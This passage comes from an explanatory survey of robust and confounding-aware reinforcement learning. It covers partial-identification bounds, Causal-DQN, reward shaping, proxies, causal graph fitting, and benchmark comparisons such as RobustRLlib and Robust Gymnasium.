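The interval is 0.3 wide because the demonstrator did not take a on 30% of visits. More records of the same kind would not narrow it. If the demonstrator took action b on the remaining visits and averaged 0.6, the mean for b lies between 0.18 and 0.88. The intervals overlap, so the records don't show which action is better. A cautious learner would choose a because its lower bound is higher. Choosing by the lower bound tends to favour whatever the demonstrator did most often.

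Uncertainty also accumulates over time. If the agent faces the same state at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, the interval for always taking action a widens to [5.6, 8.6].

### A deep Q-network that uses the lower bound

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* builds this lower bound into DQN. With r_min as the smallest possible reward, the bound on the best achievable value satisfies

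Q(s, a) = P(a | s) [ R̃(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T̃(s, a, s′) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ] + (1 − P(a | s)) [ r_min + γ min_{s′} max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ]

R̃ is the average reward in the records, and T̃ is the transition frequency. The first part treats visits as reliable when the demonstrator took action a. The second part assumes that every other visit yields the lowest reward and leads to the worst next state.

The algorithm, Causal-DQN, does not need to estimate P(a | s) separately. At each recorded step, it updates the value of the demonstrator's action toward the usual DQN target, and the value of every other action toward r_min plus the discounted value of the worst next state. Frequently chosen actions therefore receive the usual target more often. For the worst next state, the algorithm uses the state with the lowest estimated value in a random sample.

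The guarantee assumes a finite set of actions, known limits on the reward and a hidden variable that the environment draws independently at each step. The last assumption is doubtful even in the games used for testing. In Pong, the hidden variable is the opponent's position, which depends heavily on where the opponent was a moment earlier.

The researchers tested Causal-DQN on twelve Atari games, masking parts of the screen for the learners but not for the demonstrator. Each learner trained for a million steps, and each result below is the average of five runs. The last row is scaled so that a random player is 0 and the demonstrator is 1.

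| Game | Demonstrator | DQN playing the masked game | DQN trained on the demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Mean of all twelve games | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the other learners in every game and beat the demonstrator in seven of them. In Gopher, the demonstrator followed the gopher through its tunnels. Causal-DQN could not see the tunnels and learned to wait near the centre until the gopher dug its way out, which worked better.

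Two features of the experiment make the task easier than many real ones. The researchers masked parts of the screen that the demonstrator attended to but did not need, such as the score in Pong. If the hidden information had been essential, no learner could have matched the demonstrator. The DQN that played the masked games itself also had a short training budget. It usually began to improve after about three million steps, so the result shows faster learning from confounded records rather than success at an otherwise impossible task.

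The main comparison includes only versions of DQN. Adding an imitator that copies the demonstrator's usual action would be useful, because the lower bound already favours frequent actions and the demonstrator was very good.

### Using the upper bound to guide exploration

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the upper bound instead. It computes this bound by assuming the highest possible reward and the best next state whenever the demonstrator took another action, which gives 0.86 in the example above. The learner then trains in the real environment, using the bound as a guide to which states are promising.

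The guidance takes the form of an additional reward for each step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the estimated upper bound. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about the same amount. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent can't profit from collecting bonuses in a circle, and the best policy stays the same.

Errors in the bound are therefore less dangerous than in Causal-DQN, where they change the values that the policy follows. A poor Φ can slow learning but does not change which policy is best. This matters because the practical version only approximates the theory. The proof assumes that every combination of state and action can occur in the records, but with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, any exact action has probability zero. Juliani and colleagues therefore model the demonstrator's actions and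 the changes in state with normal distributions. They also average over the recorded actions instead of searching for the best one, which assumes a competent demonstrator. The result may no longer be an upper bound.

In one test, a Hopper robot could not observe its thigh joint angle, although the demonstrator could. SAC without shaping earned less than half the reward of an agent with full observations. Juliani and colleagues report that, on simulated robots and robot hands, their shaping consistently outperformed unshaped SAC and two shaping methods that ignore confounding.

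The driving records contain no busy nights, so they fail the requirement that every combination of state and action can occur, and neither bound would supply the missing data.

### Instruments and proxies

Bounds may be too wide to be useful. An engineer who wants a single answer needs an additional assumption, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates a common one with airline tickets. Sales and prices both rise in the holiday season, so higher prices appear to increase sales. The price of fuel can serve as an instrumental variable, which changes the action (here, the ticket price) and affects the outcome (sales) only through that action. If ticket prices are 10 euros higher and sales are 20 lower when fuel costs rise, and the relation is linear, each additional euro reduces sales by two. This calculation fails if expensive fuel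 also leads drivers to fly instead, because fuel prices then affect sales other than through ticket prices.

A proxy is a variable that carries information about the confounder. In the earlier example, a doctor gave aggressive treatment mainly to the patients who seemed most ill. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, and the doctor treats 80 per cent of them but only 20 per cent of the others. Treatment raises the recovery rate from 20 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 70 to 90 per cent in mild ones, but the records show that 50 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 60 per cent of untreated patients.

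If the chart recorded severity exactly, the analyst could compare patients of equal severity and average the results, which would give the true gain of 20 points. If the chart is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same adjustment gives 54 per cent with treatment and 56 per cent without. The treatment still looks harmful because patients with the same chart entry still differ in severity.

An analyst who knew the chart's error rate could correct for it. If 68 per cent of the treated patients have a chart that reads "severe" and the error rate is 20 per cent, the true share of severe cases among them is (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60 = 80 per cent. When the error rate is unknown, proximal causal learning uses a second proxy. Both proxies have to carry enough information about the confounder. One proxy must not directly affect the outcome, and the treatment must not affect the other proxy. The analyst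 generally can't confirm these conditions from the records alone, and has to justify them from knowledge of how the hospital works.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues apply proxy adjustment to offline reinforcement learning in an algorithm called PACE. They report 65 per cent higher reward under confounding, on benchmark tasks that they designed themselves.

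## What the added machinery costs and how the methods compare in tests

Even when its assumptions hold, a causal method may not be worth the computing time it takes. An engineer could use that time to vary a simulator or train a plain algorithm for longer. The choice also depends on whether protecting against one kind of shift protects against others too. If it doesn't, a robot that faces sensor noise, worn motors and a broken correlation may need a separate defence for each.

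### What each method adds

The table lists what the main methods add to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC. Inner optimisation is a search or a second training process that runs within each round of training.

| Method | Extra networks | Inner optimisation | Learned model of the environment | Data needed | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unsteady actions | None | Search for the worst observation near each state | No | Nominal experience | Radius, penalty weight, search steps |
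| ATLA | Adversary's policy and value networks | Adversary trains in turn with the agent | No | Nominal experience, plus more for the adversary | Radius, adversary's learning rates |
| CoDA | Mask network, unless a person writes the mask | None | Only to learn the mask | Records that contain every needed value of each part | Mask threshold, share of new data |
| MoCoDA | Model divided into parts | None | Yes | Records and a list of each part's parents | Which combinations to generate |
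| CDL | One network per predicted variable, plus one for the reward | Planner searches for actions | Yes | Records in which the cause and the misleading variable sometimes differ | Threshold for drawing an arrow |
| DBC | Encoder and prediction model | None | Yes, of the encoded state | Scenes in which the distraction varies | Length of the code |
| RSC-SAC | Model with a causal graph | None | Yes | Nominal experience in which the true cause predicts best | Share of altered data, sparsity weight |
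| Domain randomisation | None | None | No | An environment that the engineer can vary | What to vary and how far |
| Adversary that picks levels | None in the simplest versions | Search for levels with high regret | No | Adjustable levels and an estimate of the best return | Size of the level store, how to estimate regret |
| Plain advantages or a larger replay buffer | None | None | No | Occasional counterexamples | Batch size, buffer size, exploration |

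A method with an empty cell can still require extra computation. The penalty needs no extra network, but every search step requires another forward and backward pass through the policy network. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which puts 17 robust algorithms into one library, uses two such steps for each state.

In RSC-SAC, the rule that swaps state components takes little computation compared with training a neural network. If half of a batch of 256 Brightness transitions need a swap, the rule compares each of those 128 with 255 others on 24 components, which takes about 780,000 subtractions. The model takes more computation, although Ding and colleagues keep it small by sharing one encoder and one decoder across all variables. A short learned code identifies which variable the shared networks are processing.

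Settings also take time to tune, and a good value for one task may be poor for another. Chen and colleagues used learning rates for ATLA's adversary that varied thirtyfold across six tasks. In their runs of RSC-SAC, they altered 25 per cent of the data for walking robots but 5 per cent for a racing game, well below the 20 to 70 per cent that worked in Ding and colleagues' own tests.

### How to fit a causal graph without trying every graph

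Suppose the state has 20 variables and the action has four. A causal graph from these 24 inputs to 21 outputs (the 20 next-state variables and the reward) has 24 × 21 = 504 possible arrows. Each arrow is either present or absent, so there are 2⁵⁰⁴ possible graphs, or about 5 × 10¹⁵¹.

An algorithm can reduce this number by choosing the inputs of each output separately, because every arrow points forward in time, so no choice can create a loop. Each output still has 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sets of inputs, which makes about 352 million sets for the 21 outputs. This is far too many if the algorithm has to train a network to evaluate each one.

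A continuous relaxation replaces the choice between 0 and 1 with a number in between, which gradient descent can adjust. Ding and colleagues draw each entry of the graph from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution. For a single arrow from input i to output j, this amounts to

Gᵢⱼ = S( [φᵢⱼ + log u − log(1 − u)] / τ ), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here φᵢⱼ is a learned score for the arrow, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. With a score of 1, the entry is above one half in 73 per cent of draws. At that score, a draw of u = 0.5 gives an entry of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and above 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore makes entries almost binary while still providing a gradient for training. If an arrow improves the predictions by more than the sparsity penalty, training raises its score. The algorithm adjusts all 504 scores and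 the network weights together, without comparing whole graphs.

With the relaxation, the search is no longer guaranteed to find the best graph. Gradient descent can stop at a graph that no small change improves, even if a very different graph would predict better. Suppose two inputs carry almost the same information. If the arrow from one happens to strengthen early, the decoder learns to use that input, and the arrow from the other then adds little. The resulting graph can therefore depend on the starting values and the random draws.

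Ding and colleagues' penalty may add to this problem. It raises each entry to the power 0.1, so an entry of 0.5 contributes 93 per cent as much to the sum as an entry of 1. The sum is therefore close to a count of the arrows, but weakening an arrow barely lowers the penalty until its entry is close to zero.

Even an exhaustive search could not tell a cause from a feature that always matches it. The relaxation also does not make the graph smaller. The racing game in Chen and colleagues' library has three actions and colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers per image. A graph over the raw pixels could have about 765 million arrows.

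### Worst cases that involve several states

Optimising for a worst case can be computationally hard when the outcome in one state limits what can happen in another. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that robust MDPs with general, non-rectangular uncertainty sets are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

Suppose a road network has 30 sections, each with two possible conditions. A rectangular set, in which each section's condition varies independently, requires checking 60 conditions. If the condition of one section restricts what can happen in the others, the worst case may be any of up to 2³⁰ permitted combinations, about a billion. Some of these linked sets are still easy to handle. For example, if at most one section can be crowded, there are only 31 cases to check, including the case with no crowd.

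The state-confounded model that Ding and colleagues propose keeps some of the links and still has a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + min_{P ∈ 𝒰} E_{c ∼ P} [ E[ V(s′) | s, a, c ] ]

The recursion chooses the worst distribution of the hidden cause c afresh at each step, so it doesn't have to search over whole episodes.

### Samples and the choice of distance

Robust training can need more or fewer samples than ordinary training, depending on how the uncertainty set is defined. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can sample what follows any action in any state of the nominal environment, and worked out how many samples the best possible method needs on the hardest problems. A robust MDP always needs fewer samples than an ordinary one when total variation distance defines the uncertainty set, but can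 often need far more when the chi-squared divergence defines it.

An example suggests why the distance matters. The chi-squared divergence of an altered distribution q from the original p is

Σ (q − p)² / p

Because the chi-squared divergence divides by p, the probability of a rare event matters a great deal. Suppose an action leads to a crash once in 10,000 attempts. Within a chi-squared radius of 1, the probability of a crash can rise to 0.0101, about a hundred times its original value. If a crash is impossible, its probability stays at zero throughout the set. The learner has to tell these two cases apart, but in the first case there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 samples contain no crash.

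With total variation distance and a radius of 0.01, the worst case adds 0.01 to the probability of a crash, whether or not a crash is possible in the nominal environment. The probability becomes 0.0101 if it was nominally 0.0001, and 0.01 if it was zero, so the learner needs much less information about the rare event.

Neither result shows whether the set contains the shift that will occur in deployment. Like a KL set, a chi-squared set excludes busy nights if training had none, so the extra samples would not protect the car. The learner that Shi and colleagues study can also request a sample from any state, which a real robot can't do.

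### Measured training times

Published training times are scarce, and the most useful ones are for standard algorithms. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Chen and colleagues trained PPO for two million steps in 0.80 hours and SAC for one million steps in 1.60 hours, both on H100 processors. SAC therefore took four times as long per step, so step counts are a poor measure of computing time.

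Chen and colleagues do not report training hours for the robust algorithms, and ATLA's step count gives only a rough estimate. Its agent trains for about five million steps, which would take two hours at PPO's speed, not counting the time to train the adversary. RSC-SAC and SAC both train for one million steps, so the comparison is fair in terms of experience, but it leaves out the time RSC-SAC spends training its model and graph.

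How interactions are counted can also favour one algorithm over another. In two later robot tasks, Chen and colleagues counted the adversary's interactions as well as the agent's. On a humanoid robot, each algorithm had about 147 million interactions, which ATLA had to split equally between the agent and the adversary. In the main tests, ATLA's agent had 2.5 times as many steps as PPO, a ratio Chen and colleagues kept because ATLA's designers had used it.

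Ding and colleagues used a desktop computer with one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card but give no training times. They limit training to between 100,000 steps, on two of the driving tasks, and five million, on Stack. Sun and colleagues write that alternating adversarial training (ATLA) is computationally demanding and does not scale to images. Chen and colleagues ran it on images from the racing game, however, so it is at least feasible there.

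### Seventeen robust algorithms in one test

Most papers evaluate a new method on tasks that its designers chose. RobustRLlib runs many methods on the same tests. It contains 17 robust algorithms, two of which also enforce safety limits, and six standard algorithms. Chen and colleagues evaluated them under 273 perturbation settings: 220 in the main test, 44 in a test of separate kinds of shift and 9 in a test that includes combined shifts.

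The main test covers 20 of the algorithms on walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. Half of the 220 settings are for online algorithms, which learn by acting, and half for offline algorithms. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, froze the policy and ran it for 20 episodes in every setting. Domain randomisation and a method called RARL, in which an adversary pushes the robot, also varied the environment during training. The score is

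100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the average return. R_min is usually the return of a random policy, and R_max that of an expert or another strong reference. On Hopper the two limits are −20 and 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

The settings fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity, body shape or motor strength changes by 10 per cent at the mildest level and by 40 per cent at the most severe. Both robust and standard algorithms scored lower as the shifts grew, and the robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

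All 220 settings change physical conditions or interfere with the agent's actions. None of them breaks a correlation like the one between light and traffic, so the average gain doesn't measure how well the methods avoid relying on such correlations.

### How much of the gain comes from the method

A robust algorithm can score well just because it builds on a strong standard algorithm, so Chen and colleagues calculated two gains for each family, one over the method's own base algorithm and one over the average of all six standard algorithms. The 95 per cent intervals are in brackets.

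| Family | Gain over own base | Gain over standard average | Methods with a matched base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learner (such as ATLA and RSC-SAC) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, changed environment (such as domain randomisation) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learner | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
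| Offline, generative models | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

The generative models learn to produce possible futures, and the policy trains on those futures. These methods score 9.8 points above the standard average but only 2.5 points above IQL, the offline algorithm they build on, and the interval for the 2.5-point difference includes zero. Most of their apparent advantage therefore comes from IQL.

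Of the two methods that change the data, only RSC-IQL, an offline adaptation of Ding and colleagues' causal method, has a matched base algorithm, so the gain of −0.1 for this family must be RSC-IQL's. Rewriting the data with a causal mask made no measurable difference when gravity, friction or motor strength changed. This suggests that protection against spurious correlations brings little protection against physical changes, though it is not evidence against the method's intended use.

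Changing the environment raised scores about as much as changing the learner, and the intervals for the two online families overlap widely. The comparison is biased in both directions. ATLA trained for longer, which may explain part of the gain for changed learners. Domain randomisation trained the walking robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10 per cent, the same three factors that the test changed. Its result therefore shows how much varying the environment can help when the engineer correctly guesses what will shift.

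### Whether robustness carries over

Chen and colleagues used the 44 separate settings to test whether each method works best against the shift it targets. They ran the online algorithms in 22 settings on Hopper and the offline ones in the same 22. The settings add noise to observations, interfere with actions, change the robot's dynamics or introduce delays of a few milliseconds.

Among the online algorithms, domain randomisation built on SAC did best under changed dynamics, which it targets, and under delayed actions. ATLA with the 2020 penalty did best under false observations, which it targets, and under altered actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths.

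For the two leading online methods, however, the stated target predicted one strength, and the unexpected result was a second strength. Similarly, in the main test, the families that model changes in dynamics did best when dynamics changed. A method's stated target is therefore some guide to where it will work, but a poor guide to where else it will work or whether another method will do better. Most of the evidence on individual shifts comes from one simulated robot, so the ranking may differ on another.

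Some of the carry-over plausibly occurs because a weaker motor and a delayed command both change how quickly the body responds, so practice with one may help with the other. A broken correlation between light and traffic has no such overlap with a weaker motor. This explanation fits the earlier tests on Ding and colleagues' tasks, where ATLA's resistance to false observations did not help when a correlation broke.

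Combined shifts were harder than any single one. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline algorithms with several conditions changed at once, using ranges from earlier robotics projects. On Hopper, these conditions included friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, noise and delay. Both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores. Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most, but the next most harmful shift depended on the task. Delay cut the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. On a pushing task, moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered the score by about a quarter.

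The size of a change was also a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues trained a model, which controls two robot arms using camera images and instructions, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Heavy blur altered the images by only 13 per cent but reduced performance to a third of its nominal level. A brightness change altered them about seven times as much but barely affected performance. A defence that limits only the numerical size of a perturbation would treat the brightness change as the greater threat.

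A method can also earn high reward and still fail in a way that matters in deployment. In a drawer-opening task, domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, each succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR kept the strain on the robot's joints within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes, while domain randomisation did so in none.

### Independent evidence on broken correlations

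RSC is the only method family in RobustRLlib that targets semantic shift, a category that includes blurred images, changed colours and moved goals as well as altered relations between objects. Most of these changes do not break a spurious correlation. The test closest to the original problem uses a version of the Door task, with online algorithms only. Chen and colleagues chart its scores without giving the numbers, and in the text they name the best methods for other kinds of shift but not for this one. The library therefore provides no figure to compare with RSC-SAC's original score of 0.61 on Door.

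The library's version of RSC may also differ from the original in a way that matters for Door. Ding and colleagues replace a randomly chosen component of the state. Chen and colleagues say their version changes the variables marked in the graph as non-causal for the reward. That would suit a distraction such as the colour of a cube, but in Door both the distance and the height of the handle affect the reward. If the code matches the description and the graph is correct, it would never produce the missing combination of a near door and a high handle.

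*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had tested the method earlier. Its benchmark has more than 60 tasks in which the user can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or physics, but its experiments include only a few robust algorithms. Like ATLA's experiments, they show the value of strong tests. PPO lost more reward when a language model chose the false observations for a simulated robot than under random noise from the same range.

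On versions of Door and Lift, Gu and colleagues found RSC more robust than ATLA and DBC, with a stable reward throughout training. This agrees with the original results, but in this test the disturbance was active during training as well as testing. The agents could therefore learn under the pattern they would later face, unlike a policy that learned a shortcut in the nominal environment. The comparison also left out plain SAC and domain randomisation, so it can't show whether the causal model justified the added machinery.

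Neither benchmark is fully independent of the method, because Laixi Shi is a joint first author of both Ding and colleagues' paper and *Robust Gymnasium*, and co-wrote *RobustRLlib*. Gu and colleagues nevertheless point out that RSC may need to train more efficiently because it generates extra data while the policy is learning.
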